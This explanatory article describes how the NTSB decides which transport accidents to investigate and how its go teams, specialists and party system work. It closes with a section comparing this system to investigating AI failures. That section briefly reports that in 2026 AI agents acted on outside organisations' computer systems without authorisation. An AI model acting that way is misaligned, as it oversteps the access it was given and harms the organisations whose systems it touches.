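# How the NTSB Launches and Leads Accident Investigations, and What Could Carry Over to AI Failures

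## What is the NTSB, and how does one of its investigations run?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other "modes" of transportation, such as highway, marine, railroad and pipeline. For each accident, the NTSB determines a probable cause, a formal finding of why the accident happened, and then recommends changes to whoever could prevent a repeat. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents and thousands of other events since 1967, and has issued more than 15,700 safety recommendations.

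The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) tells Congress that the agency has no authority to regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or to start enforcement action. Those powers belong to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees airlines, aircraft makers and pilots. The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020) that about 1,200 recommendations are open at any given time. By the NTSB's count, recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. That is a high share for an agency that cannot compel anyone, but it excludes open recommendations, and the NTSB itself judges whether a recipient has done enough.

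### Why Congress separated it from the regulators

Federal accident investigation is about forty years older than the NTSB. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding the causes of aircraft accidents, and in 1940 that responsibility passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the law that created the Department of Transportation, with the NTSB inside it. Congress expected one organisation with a clear mission to do more for safety than separate agencies for each mode of transport could. The NTSB opened on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

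While the NTSB was part of the Department, it often had to investigate the FAA, which belonged to the same department, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*. To avoid conflicts between the two, Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act in 1974, which took the NTSB out of the Department on 1 April 1975. Congress reasoned that an agency could do the NTSB's work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The Department runs parts of the transport system and regulates much of the rest, so an accident can expose a fault in its own work. The Act also authorised the NTSB to evaluate how well other government agencies handle transportation safety.

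On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. Investigators established that four bolts meant to hold the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the company's process for removing parts. It also named the FAA as a contributor because the regulator's surveillance and audit planning had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem. If the NTSB had still been inside the Department of Transportation, it would have been criticizing a sister agency under the same Secretary, and nobody can know whether it would have made the same finding about the FAA.

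The Board's independence rests partly on how Congress set it up. Under the *General organization* section of the U.S. Code, the President appoints five members with the Senate's consent for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one political party, and at least three must have technical standing in a field such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors. The statute lets the President remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the NTSB issued its 2025 report, four members were serving and one seat was vacant.

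Career staff, not Board members, run NTSB investigations. One investigator, called the investigator-in-charge, leads each case from launch to draft report, and Board members vote on the most important reports. The NTSB had a workforce of 416 in September 2025.

### From notification to recommendations

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes the general stages that every investigation goes through: notification and the decision to investigate, fact gathering, analysis and probable cause, a final report, and advocacy for the recommendations. The stages overlap. Investigators may study the weather while they wait for an aircraft's logbooks, or return to the manufacturer with new questions after analyzing an engine.

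**Notification and launch.** Under the federal regulation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the NTSB begins by monitoring the situation and assessing the available facts. It then tells the people and organisations it thinks will be affected how large a response to expect. The leadership of the office for that mode of transport decides whether to launch, which means sending investigators to the scene. In marine cases, the US Coast Guard usually leads and the NTSB supports it. The NTSB does not investigate crime, and if an accident turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead.

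**Fact gathering.** For a serious accident, the NTSB sends a "go team" of its on-call specialists. Much of the evidence is away from the scene, in maintenance records, flight logs and interviews, and investigators keep collecting it long after they leave. They also rely on the agency's own laboratories, which in 2025 completed 529 readouts of vehicle recorders and other electronic devices. Under its party system, the NTSB admits companies, unions or other agencies as "parties" to an investigation because they can supply technical expertise. The NTSB credits this system with letting it handle its yearly caseload of roughly 1,200 events in aviation and 60 in all other modes combined.

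The agency sometimes also holds a public hearing to question witnesses. It held one after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The hearing took 33 hours over three days.

**Analysis and probable cause.** Specialists work out the sequence of events, and the team drafts a report with a writer-editor who knows the technical language of that mode of transport. The draft describes the accident, reviews the analysis and gives the probable cause. The probable cause usually includes the earlier failures that led to a part breaking. In the Alaska Airlines case, the panel came off because its bolts were missing. Boeing's procedures already required the bolts, so a recommendation to fit them would have done little. The NTSB therefore traced the accident to the reasons workers could reopen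 a panel without the required record and close it without its hardware.

The NTSB's report listed ten safety issues, including some that did not cause the accident, such as the loss of the cockpit voice recorder's audio, gaps in how airlines train crews to use their oxygen systems, and the danger that a sudden loss of pressure poses to infants on an adult's lap. An NTSB investigation can also identify hazards that could contribute to a future accident.

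**The report.** The director of the office for that mode can approve a report under delegated authority, or the Board can debate and adopt it at a public meeting. Delegation is by far the commoner route. In 2025 the Board itself adopted 18 investigation reports, while staff issued 1,418 under delegated authority, so the members voted on about one in eighty. (GAO's 2020 account, in which the Board votes on every report, does not fit these figures.)

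**Safety recommendations** go to regulators, manufacturers, states, companies or anyone else in a position to act. The Alaska Airlines report contained 19 new ones for the FAA and Boeing, and repeated five older ones. NTSB staff then keep in touch with each recipient and track what it does. Investigations and studies also prompt many improvements without a formal recommendation. The NTSB calls these "safety actions" and counted 356 of them in 2025. The comparable figure in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* was 193.

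The NTSB can issue recommendations before it determines a probable cause, including urgent ones if the Board judges that immediate action is necessary to avoid imminent loss of life. After the Washington collision, investigators found that the separation between helicopters on one route and aircraft using one of the runways was too small. The NTSB sent urgent recommendations to the FAA on 7 March 2025, 37 days after the accident, and by the agency's account the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The full investigation ended in early 2026.

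The NTSB generally tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, depending on the complexity of the case and its investigators' workload. Its best-known recent cases fit that range. The Washington collision took about a year, the Alaska Airlines accident a little over 17 months, and the case of the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, almost 20. These cases drew intense public attention and the agency gave them a great deal of staff time, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary one takes.

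### Cause without blame

Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* adds that the agency does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The rule on investigative hearings, which CustomsMobile reprints, uses almost the same words. An investigation has no prosecutor or defendant, and the NTSB imposes no penalty at the end.

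The law of evidence is mostly what separates an NTSB finding from blame, even when the finding reads very much like blame, as in the Alaska Airlines statement that the accident happened "due to Boeing's failure." The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. Recordings from cockpits and surface vehicles are protected separately. A court can order their release to a litigant only after the judge has examined them in private and decided that the litigant cannot have a fair trial without them, and the court must then restrict who sees them.

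Congress also forbids the NTSB to disclose safety information that someone volunteers outside an accident investigation if the Board finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering the same kind of information (OpenJurist, *49 USC 1114*).

These rules are meant to make witnesses more willing to talk. A mechanic who skipped a step, or a company whose procedure was faulty, has a strong reason to keep quiet if a plaintiff can use the investigator's report as evidence. Barring that use removes part of the reason, though it is hard to say how much, and we can't tell from the rules alone how much more freely witnesses talk.

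The protection also has limits. The bar on using reports covers civil suits for damages and does not mention criminal trials. Victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. A company in an NTSB investigation therefore still has lawyers and faces legal risk.

### The same question for AI

Three terms come up in comparisons between this system and AI failures. An **AI agent** is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program, for example, might read files, run commands, search the web and send messages before reporting back. The **developer** is the company that trains and releases the underlying AI model. The organisation that uses the agent is often a different one, much as an airline is distinct from the maker of its aircraft. An **activity log** is the time-stamped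 record of the commands an agent ran, the tools it used, the text it produced and the responses it received. It is the nearest thing an AI agent has to a flight recorder, but it may be stored on the developer's or user's computers, and an outside investigator would have to ask for it.

The NTSB model now comes up in discussions of AI because, in 2026, AI agents acted on outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation, and the agents' developers did most of the investigating. In 1974, Congress objected to a milder version of that arrangement, in which the investigators shared a department with a regulator whose failures they might have to report. A developer that investigates its own agent has a more direct stake in the findings, although it also has the logs and the people who understand the system. The NTSB has no role in such cases because its mandate covers only transportation,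 but AI already affects its work. In April 2026, it told Congress that increasingly complex transport systems, including some that use AI, had brought new investigative challenges, and it asked for money to train its staff to meet them.

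## How does the NTSB decide where to send investigators?

The NTSB decides separately whether to investigate an accident and whether to send anyone to the scene. Congress has settled much of the question of what to investigate in advance. Officials often have to decide about travel outside office hours, before anybody knows much about what happened. Both decisions depend on someone promptly reporting the accident to the agency.

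### How the NTSB hears of an accident

Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator, meaning whoever causes or authorizes the flight, such as an airline or a private owner, to notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" after an accident (*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, 49 CFR Part 830). The rule covers US civil aircraft anywhere in the world, foreign civil aircraft in the United States, and government aircraft outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Operators must also report an overdue aircraft that is believed to have had an accident, so an airline that loses contact with a flight can't wait until somebody finds the wreckage.

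An aircraft accident is legally defined as an event that happens between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. A death counts if it comes within 30 days. Serious injuries include harm to an internal organ, a hospital stay of more than 48 hours, and any broken bone other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. Damage is substantial if it weakens the structure or impairs the way the aircraft flies, and would normally require a major repair. Dented skin, the failure of a single engine, and damage to the tires, flaps, wingtips or landing gear don't count, so a hard landing that damages only the landing gear and injures no one is not an accident. A drone crash counts if it kills or seriously injures someone, or if it substantially damages a drone that holds an airworthiness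 certificate.

Owners sometimes dispute the NTSB's decision to class an event as an accident. If nobody died, the U.S. Code requires the employee who made that decision to tell the owner or operator that they can appeal to the Board.

Operators must also report certain serious incidents at once, even if nobody was hurt:

- a malfunction or failure of the flight controls
- a crew member whose injury or illness leaves them unable to do their job
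- an engine failure that throws out debris other than through the exhaust
- a fire in flight, or a collision in flight
- damage to other people's property above $25,000
- on large multi-engine aircraft, the loss of thrust from two or more engines, an evacuation that uses the emergency exits, or an electrical or hydraulic failure that leaves the crew dependent on a backup
- the loss of all or part of a propeller blade, unless it simply hit the ground
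- damage to helicopter rotor blades that requires major repair
- the complete loss of more than half of the cockpit displays
- an automatic collision warning, on a flight under instrument rules, that the crew has to obey to avert a substantial risk of collision
- an airline flight that lands on or departs from a taxiway or the wrong runway, or a runway incursion that forces another crew to act immediately to avoid a collision

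An airline must notify the NTSB when a crew mistakes a taxiway for a runway and lands on it, even if the landing is safe. The NTSB therefore hears about many failures that could have become accidents. The law requires it to investigate aviation accidents but lets it decide whether to investigate incidents like this one.

In the first call, the operator gives whatever it knows about the aircraft's type and registration, the pilot's name, the time and position, the number of people aboard, the number killed or seriously hurt, and any dangerous cargo. Within 10 days of an accident, the operator files a written report with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to give one. After an incident, it files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

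Operators also have to protect the evidence until the NTSB takes custody of it or releases it. Before then, nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage or keep the public safe, and anyone who moves it should first photograph or sketch how it lay, if possible. The operator must keep the flight and voice recordings, the maintenance records, and internal documents and memoranda about the event. These rules give a team that is still hours away a reasonable chance of finding the scene intact. The nearest equivalent for a failed AI agent would be a duty to keep its activity logs and the developer's internal messages about the failure.

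Railroads work to fixed deadlines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad must telephone the National Response Center, a federal emergency hotline, within two hours if:

- a passenger or employee has died, or at least two people from the train need to be admitted to hospital
- the crew has evacuated a passenger train
- a damaged tank car has released hazardous material or forced the public to evacuate
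- someone has died at a grade crossing, where a road crosses the track

Railroads have four hours to report an accident if the only trigger is damage, which must total at least $150,000, or at least $25,000 if the accident damages a passenger train. If the accident happens in a remote area, the four hours start when the first railroad employee away from the scene hears about it. The dollar thresholds date from 1988, so inflation has steadily made smaller accidents reportable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a railroad fatality as a death at the time of the accident or within 24 hours, which is narrower than the definition in aviation.

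The NTSB depends on the Coast Guard to alert it to serious marine accidents. The Coast Guard makes a preliminary investigation of every marine accident and notifies the NTSB when one qualifies as a "major marine casualty", a longtime member of the NTSB's marine office explained in WorkBoat, a trade magazine.

### What Congress requires the NTSB to investigate

The main list of the NTSB's duties is in 49 U.S.C. 1131, *General authority*. The duty to investigate every civil aircraft accident is in section 1132. The table lists these duties alongside the number of investigations each office launched from 2014 to 2018, according to GAO's 2020 report.

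| Mode | Must investigate | May choose to investigate | Launched, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Every civil aircraft accident; accidents of government aircraft outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Incidents | 992 |
| Highway | None | Any highway accident, including those at grade crossings | 77 |
| Railroad | Accidents with a death or substantial property damage; most passenger-train accidents | Most crossing and trespasser cases | 57 (with pipeline and hazardous materials) |
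| Pipeline | Accidents with a death, substantial property damage or significant environmental harm | Others that meet the general clause described below | Included in the railroad figure |
| Marine | Major marine casualties, under rules written jointly with the Coast Guard | Others that meet the general clause | 161 |

A general clause lets the NTSB investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic, that involves recurring problems, or whose investigation would serve the agency's purposes, so in practice it can investigate any transport accident it chooses.

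The NTSB has more discretion over marine accidents than the table shows. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Marine casualty investigation by the Board*, it "may" investigate any major marine casualty. It must investigate when an accident involves a Coast Guard vessel and a private one and causes at least one death or $75,000 in damage. In two other situations, it must investigate if it and the head of the Coast Guard agree that it should.

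Congress rewrote the railroad and highway clauses in May 2024. Before then, the NTSB had to investigate every railroad accident that caused a death or substantial property damage or involved a passenger train. It now has to investigate crossing and trespasser accidents only if someone on a passenger train died or was seriously hurt, though it can choose to investigate others. The NTSB therefore usually has no duty to investigate a death at a crossing, even though the railroad must report it within two hours. The old highway clause had the NTSB select accidents "in cooperation with a State". The NTSB now investigates alongside any state inquiry, and the two must coordinate so that each gets timely access to the information it needs.

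The NTSB also has a good deal of freedom in how it meets its duty to investigate. It must "investigate or have investigated" the accidents on the list, "in detail the Board prescribes", so it can decide how thorough the work should be and let someone else do the fieldwork. At the NTSB's request, the Secretary of Transportation may investigate and report the facts, which the NTSB then uses to establish the cause. This is not allowed if anyone has alleged government misconduct or neglect, which keeps the Department of Transportation from gathering the facts about its own failures. Other federal agencies may take part in an NTSB investigation but not in the decision about probable cause.

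An NTSB investigation also takes priority over any other federal investigation, except in marine cases. The FBI takes priority instead if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds signs of an intentional crime, though the NTSB may continue its own work. Since 2024, if the NTSB has not finished a report within two years of the accident, it has had to explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days until the report is finished.

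In a 2006 audit, GAO criticised the NTSB's duty to investigate every aviation accident. In 2005, the NTSB investigated nearly 2,000 aviation accidents and 47 in all other modes combined. GAO argued that the duty leaves fewer people for accidents in other modes that may have broader safety implications. The argument has force, since a private pilot's hard landing can take up time that investigators might have spent on a train collision. But the duty also means that the NTSB can't pass over an awkward aviation accident, and that every one ends with a cause on record. The agency saves staff time by doing much of the work from the office.

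### Who decides to travel

Robert Sumwalt served on the Board from 2006 to 2021 and chaired it for the last four of those years. Writing for Informa Markets, he described how a launch begins. The NTSB's Response Operations Center, which coordinates launches, texts the people on call that a conference call will start in 15 minutes. On this "Chairman's Call", senior officials go over what they know and decide whether to send a full go team and whether a Board member will go with it. They may hold another call to settle the size of the team, its travel, and how much help it will need from the offices that handle the press, government relations, victims' families and legal questions. If the accident happens during working hours, which Sumwalt found was rare, officials meet in a situation room at headquarters.

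Sumwalt travelled with 36 go teams in 15 years and took part in many other calls about how large a response to make. These calls seem to be for the biggest accidents, while the office for the relevant mode of transport assesses smaller ones itself. In 2006, GAO found that the director of the rail, pipeline and hazardous materials office decided which accidents to investigate.

Sumwalt gives no formula for the decision, but the NTSB's definition of a "major accident" comes closest to one. As GAO reported it in 2006, an accident is major if it is catastrophic, if it significantly affects public confidence or transportation safety, or if it involves an issue that the NTSB is already examining in a safety study or special investigation. An accident can therefore qualify without a large death toll, and a modest one may qualify because the agency is studying its subject at the time.

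GAO also found that the NTSB applied the label "major" differently across modes. The NTSB counted every marine, highway, rail, pipeline or hazardous-materials accident it chose to investigate as major and sent investigators to the scene. In aviation, where it cannot refuse a case, it sent investigators to major accidents and gave the others a more limited inquiry.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification*, updated in October 2024, now sorts aviation cases into four classes. Class 1 is for very significant accidents, which generally involve airliner-type aircraft and commercial flights. A senior investigator-in-charge leads a large team, specialists run several investigative groups, and the team usually spends considerable time at the scene. The Board may debate the result at a public meeting. Class 2 investigations also have a large team and a broad scope, and may involve very complex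 systems, several organisations, or poor risk controls at the operator, manufacturer, maintenance company and regulator.

In a Class 3 investigation, one investigator-in-charge, with specialists as needed, looks for the safety issues behind an accident. The team may travel or work entirely remotely. Class 4 covers accidents with a simple, well-documented sequence of events. The NTSB generally does these investigations remotely, although the investigator-in-charge occasionally goes to the scene. It publishes a report with a probable cause within six months.

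The NTSB works remotely to limit costs. Many accidents have similar causes, and the agency believes that studying another one in detail may produce no new safety information. It formally adopted this approach at least as early as 2004, when its aviation office, short of regional investigators, told staff to travel more selectively and spend less effort on accidents with little safety "payback", according to GAO. In what GAO called "desk investigations", NTSB staff gathered facts from FAA inspectors by mail, email or telephone.

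The NTSB can change an investigation's class if new safety issues emerge, which helps correct a bad first guess. This safeguard is weaker when nobody from the NTSB has seen the wreckage, because the investigator can only react to what an FAA inspector or the operator reports, and both may miss a detail that would show the case is important. The NTSB has accepted that risk for its smaller cases.

### GAO's audit of how the NTSB chose

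GAO found in 2006 that some NTSB offices had written rules for selecting accidents and others did not. To choose from about 6 million crashes a year, the highway office ranked crashes in four tiers based on severity, property damage and other factors. It investigated 32 crashes in 2005.

The marine office looked at selected accidents with six or more deaths or at least $500,000 in damage, and additional guidance extended this to accidents with one death or $75,000 in damage. It investigated three accidents that year.

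The rail, pipeline and hazardous materials office had no written criteria for choosing accidents beyond the statute. Its officials told GAO that choosing was difficult with so few staff. In 2005, the NTSB investigated 9 of 3,191 railroad accidents, while the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroads, investigated 98. The gap reflects staffing more than reluctance, since the regulator had 435 field inspectors and the NTSB had 13 railroad investigators.

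People in the rail industry told GAO that the NTSB mostly investigated large or controversial accidents. They argued that small accidents can share root causes with large ones and warn of them, so an agency that waits for a disaster may miss the chance to prevent it. One asked why the NTSB had not investigated four accidents in 2006 that together caused a death, several injuries and significant damage. At least three of the four were collisions, and the NTSB had already put train collisions on its "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements it considers critical.

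NTSB officials replied that they give safety issues they have already identified a lower priority than new ones. For example, if the agency has already explained why trains collide and recommended automatic controls to prevent collisions, it may learn little from investigating another one. GAO thought this reasonable, but said the NTSB had never written the policy down or told the industry about it.

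The reply explains why the NTSB would skip a small accident of a familiar kind, but not how it would find a new problem in a small accident it never examined, which was the industry's stronger point. The law at the time also required the NTSB to investigate, or have someone else investigate, any railroad accident with a death or substantial property damage, and at least one of the four accidents was fatal. The Federal Railroad Administration may have investigated some of them, but the decision not to send anyone looks more like a way of coping with too few staff than a reading of the law.

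### Whether the NTSB wrote the missing criteria

GAO recommended that the NTSB adopt written, risk-based criteria for choosing which accidents to investigate in every mode of transportation. For aviation, the NTSB could instead explain which accidents it investigates at the scene and which remotely. The NTSB agreed. In April 2008, GAO told Congress that the agency had "transparent, risk-based criteria" for choosing which rail, pipeline, hazardous-materials and aviation accidents to investigate at the scene, but did not yet have them for marine accidents. GAO later marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented".

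The NTSB prioritizes rail, pipeline and hazardous-materials accidents by factors that include whether there was a collision or derailment and whether anyone was killed or injured, according to GAO's 2008 description of the policy. The highway policy ranks accidents partly by the number of deaths. For aviation, the NTSB uses its four published classes.

The NTSB still relies on thresholds to select marine accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for marine casualties classify a casualty as major if it involves the loss of six or more lives, the loss of a powered vessel of 100 gross tons or more, initial damage estimates of at least $500,000, or a serious threat to life, property or the environment. The $75,000 threshold applies to collisions and other casualties that involve both a government vessel and a private one. Under an agreement with the Coast Guard that WorkBoat describes,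 the NTSB may also choose to lead if a case is serious enough, for example if three or more people die on a commercial passenger vessel, or if someone dies when a ship damages a bridge. The *Dali*'s destruction of the Key Bridge meets the bridge criterion. According to the same article, the marine office investigates 30 to 40 accidents a year, which is consistent with GAO's count of 161 launches in five years and is about ten times the 2005 figure.

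The highway office has said the most about how it chooses. Simon (2021), in *NTSB*, an article for the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, reported four questions that its director, Rob Molloy, said his staff of about 30 ask about a crash:

- Is public interest high, and could the Board help to restore confidence?
- Might the crash reveal safety issues that nobody has addressed?
- Can the NTSB make a difference or bring a perspective that others lack?
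- Does it have the resources?

These questions help organize the discussion, but two officials could answer them differently about the same crash. The NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety*, updated in April 2025, is more concrete. It says the office investigates crashes with national safety implications or many deaths, and crashes that attract high interest because of their circumstances or an emerging technology. Its examples include bridge collapses, school-bus and motorcoach crashes, collisions at grade crossings, and crashes that involve automated vehicles.

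Molloy's account also differs from the rule that rail officials gave GAO in 2006. In *Talking Trucking and Highway Safety with NTSB Expert Rob Molloy* (Cullen, 2020), he explained that the highway office sometimes takes a crash because the problem is familiar. It may want to show the value of an improvement already on its Most Wanted List, or it may not have looked at a type of crash, such as one in a work zone, for some time. Congress also names "problems of a recurring character" as a reason to investigate. A known problem can therefore favour an investigation by the highway office even though it can count against one by the rail office. Another investigation of a known problem may uncover nothing new, but a recent, well-publicised crash can help the agency press regulators who have ignored its earlier recommendations.

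The written criteria met GAO's recommendation that the NTSB state how it chooses accidents to investigate, but they don't establish whether it chooses the right ones. Deaths, injuries and public interest still strongly influence its choices, which the rail industry complained about in 2006 and the agency openly acknowledges.

### Three accidents under these rules

Suppose a regional jet hits the ground short of the runway at night and several passengers die. The airline must call the nearest NTSB office immediately and preserve the recorders, the maintenance records and its own memoranda. It would also have to call if it had only lost contact with the jet and feared a crash. The NTSB must investigate, and its investigation takes priority over the FAA's. Senior officials soon join a Chairman's Call. They would almost certainly send a go team, very probably with a Board member, because the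 accident is catastrophic and affects public confidence. The case would almost certainly be Class 1.

The details of an airline accident affect how the NTSB investigates more than whether it investigates. If an airliner hits a military helicopter, as in the Washington collision, the law requires the NTSB to bring in the military authorities. If the evidence points to a bomb, the FBI takes priority. An airline accident can draw a large response even if nobody dies. Nobody was seriously injured when the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines aircraft, and the event counted as an accident under the regulations because of the damage to the aircraft, but the NTSB still carried out a full investigation.

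In a familiar kind of private-plane crash, a single-engine plane runs out of fuel and comes down in a field, buckling a wing and breaking the pilot's arm. Either the broken arm or the buckled wing is enough to make this an accident, so the pilot must notify the NTSB immediately and file a written report within 10 days. The NTSB must investigate and publish a probable cause.

The NTSB is unlikely to send anyone. The sequence of events is simple and the cause is well known, so the case belongs in Class 4. An investigator-in-charge would work from the pilot's statement, photographs, records and whatever an FAA inspector finds in the field, and would finish within six months. The report might come with a safety message to other pilots about fuel planning. If the investigator learned that the fuel gauge had read half full, and that other owners of the same model had complained about their gauges,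 the case could move up to Class 3 and bring in specialists. If the pilot had escaped unhurt with damage only to the landing gear and one wingtip, the event would not have counted as an accident, and the NTSB would probably never have heard of it.

**A fatal truck crash.** Suppose a tractor-trailer runs into the back of a car on an interstate and kills the car's driver. The state police will investigate. The NTSB has no duty to do so and almost certainly won't. An average of 104 people a day died on US roads in 2020, by Molloy's count, while the NTSB's highway office launched about 15 investigations a year between 2014 and 2018.

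Other facts would make a launch more likely. Molloy's office investigated a crash near Miami, Oklahoma, where a truck ran into a line of stopped cars and killed so many people that the crash would have been near the top of any ranking. A single death in a work zone might be enough if the office had not examined a work-zone crash for several years and had a team free. The office might investigate a crash that hurt nobody if the truck had been driving itself. It investigated a minor collision in Las Vegas between a tractor-trailer and an autonomous shuttle bus, which the host of the trucking podcast that interviewed Molloy thought too small to deserve the attention. In all these cases, the NTSB would work alongside the state's investigators, because its priority over other federal agencies does not extend to the states.

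## Who travels to the scene, and what do they do in the first days?

The NTSB decides before any accident happens who will travel to the scene. Specialists from across the agency take turns on call and must be reachable 24 hours a day during their turn, according to the NTSB's current description of its go teams.

The most detailed public account of the routine is the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), which gives staff guidance for the largest air accidents. The Board's members never adopted it, and staff may depart from it when a case calls for that. The agency's list of guides, *Investigation Guides and Procedures*, still included the manual in January 2009.

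The NTSB seems never to have published a replacement for the manual. It rewrote its regulations in *Investigation Procedures* (2017), so the rules quoted in the manual are out of date. The manual's outline of the routine is less dated. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, a guide for companies' press staff revised in August 2024, describes the same command post, organisational meeting and evening progress meetings.

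### The duty roster

In 2002, the NTSB drew up a new roster every week, and again whenever a team launched. It listed everyone on standby, along with their division chiefs, the Board members and the heads of the support offices. People on call had to be able to reach the airport within about two hours of hearing about an accident, at any time of day. Anyone who lived too far away to go home first and still make it in time had to bring clothes to the office. In its current public description, the NTSB sets no time limit and asks only that specialists respond "as quickly as possible".

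Most go-team members don't pack a suitcase in advance, because the next accident could be in Florida or Alaska, but they keep their tools, hard hats, goggles and steel-toed shoes ready. The investigator-in-charge carries more. In 2002, the NTSB's checklist for that job, an appendix to the agency's manual, included at least 50 business cards, two passports, three weeks' supply of medicine, and a single notebook to cover the case from the first phone call to the Board's final meeting.

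Teams fly on airlines or government aircraft. When the manual came out, the FAA lent the NTSB planes that held from five or six passengers up to 16. If seats ran short, they went to the people with the most urgent work in the first few hours. That usually meant the structures and systems specialists, who would oversee work on the wreckage, and the operations specialist, who would deal with the airline and the pilots' union. Trainees had to find another way there.

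The size of the team depends on the likely scope of the work, the number of casualties, the type of aircraft, the weather, public interest and how busy the specialists already are. A runway collision might need only air traffic control and operations specialists, perhaps with someone to study human performance. If there were signs of a mechanical fault, the team would also include specialists in structures, systems, engines and maintenance records. On a small team, one person may cover several of these subjects.

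Early reports of an accident are often wrong, so the manual recommends bringing a specialist if there is any doubt and sending them home later if the team doesn't need them. An unnecessary trip wastes a plane ticket and a few days of someone's time, but if a specialist arrives late, others may have already moved or damaged the evidence.

### Holding the scene until the team arrives

The regional office that covers the area typically sends at least one investigator to the site without waiting for the go team. The NTSB calls this job the "stakedown". The regional investigator stands in for the investigator-in-charge until the team arrives and must stay at the scene until someone relieves them.

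Part of an NTSB investigator's job is to be at the scene, because police officers, firefighters and reporters may not otherwise know which agency is in charge. For this reason, the NTSB wanted its staff to reach remote crash sites even if conditions kept them from staying long. At this stage, the regional investigator is allowed to tell reporters only that the team is on its way, who is leading it, which Board member is coming, whom to contact and when to expect them.

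Meanwhile, the regional investigator gathers as much information as possible for the arriving team. The investigator-in-charge phones for a first account before take-off and, if possible, again from the aircraft. After briefing the team, the regional investigator may lead a working group, help in some other way or go home.

### What each specialist collects

The NTSB gives eight examples of the specialties on an aviation team:

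| Specialty | What the specialist collects |
|---|---|
| Operations | The history of the flight, and the crew's duties over as many earlier days as seem relevant |
| Structures | A record of the wreckage and the scene, including the impact angles, which help to show the aircraft's course and attitude before it hit |
| Powerplants | Evidence from the engines, propellers and engine accessories |
| Systems | Evidence from the hydraulic, electrical and pneumatic systems, the instruments and the flight controls |
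| Air traffic control | Radar and other tracking data, and the exchanges between controllers and pilots |
| Weather | Data for a wide area around the scene, from the National Weather Service and sometimes local TV stations |
| Human performance | Information on the crew's fatigue, medication, alcohol and drug use, medical history, training and workload, and on the design of their equipment |
| Survival factors | A record of impact forces, injuries, the evacuation, local emergency planning and the rescue |

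The 2002 manual also lists specialists for maintenance records, aircraft performance, metallurgy and the two flight recorders. The investigator-in-charge can form more groups, for example to interview witnesses or examine how the airport's fire crews responded.

Each specialist heads a working group whose other members mostly come from the parties, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. The NTSB estimated in 2002 that an investigation of this size could involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties, so NTSB employees may be a minority at the command post.

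Teams for other modes work the same way with fewer groups. Weather, human performance and survival factors specialists respond to accidents of all kinds. The NTSB's 2024 guidance also has groups for operations, maintenance records and vehicle recorders in every mode. The other specialists depend on the vehicle and what it travels on:

- **Railroad** teams have track and signals groups. Locomotive engineers, signal specialists and track engineers lead the work.
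- **Highway** teams have groups for the motor carrier (the trucking or bus company), the vehicle and the road, and sometimes one that maps the scene. They include a mechanical expert on trucks or buses and a highway engineer.
- **Marine** teams add an engineering group.

Some of the work takes place in Washington. The groups that read flight recorders and cockpit voice recorders meet at headquarters, so the recorders are sent there. The investigator-in-charge contacts these groups before each evening's progress meeting and passes on what they have learned. Specialists who work mainly with data, such as meteorologists, may also stay in Washington and support the team from there.

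### The Board member, the press officer and the family specialist

A major launch includes three people who do not investigate. A Board member serves as the official spokesperson, and the members take turns traveling. A public affairs officer arranges briefings and answers reporters' questions. A transportation disaster assistance specialist works with the victims' families.

In 1996 Congress gave the NTSB the job of assisting families after aviation accidents, and in 2008 it added passenger rail. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that it coordinates help for victims and their families from the federal government and other organisations. It sends specialists to major airline accidents and to accidents involving Amtrak or high-speed passenger trains. These specialists also support local family-assistance work after other accidents with many casualties, such as a motorcoach crash. Medical examiners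 and other local authorities, not the NTSB, release the names of the dead.

Having a Board member speak to the press and specialists work with families protects the investigators' time. In 2002, the NTSB told staff to minimize the investigator-in-charge's part in family briefings and to book the family specialists into a different hotel from the investigators. Because the Board member is a presidential appointee who speaks on television about evidence they didn't gather, the investigator-in-charge has to prepare them carefully.

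### The first day at the scene

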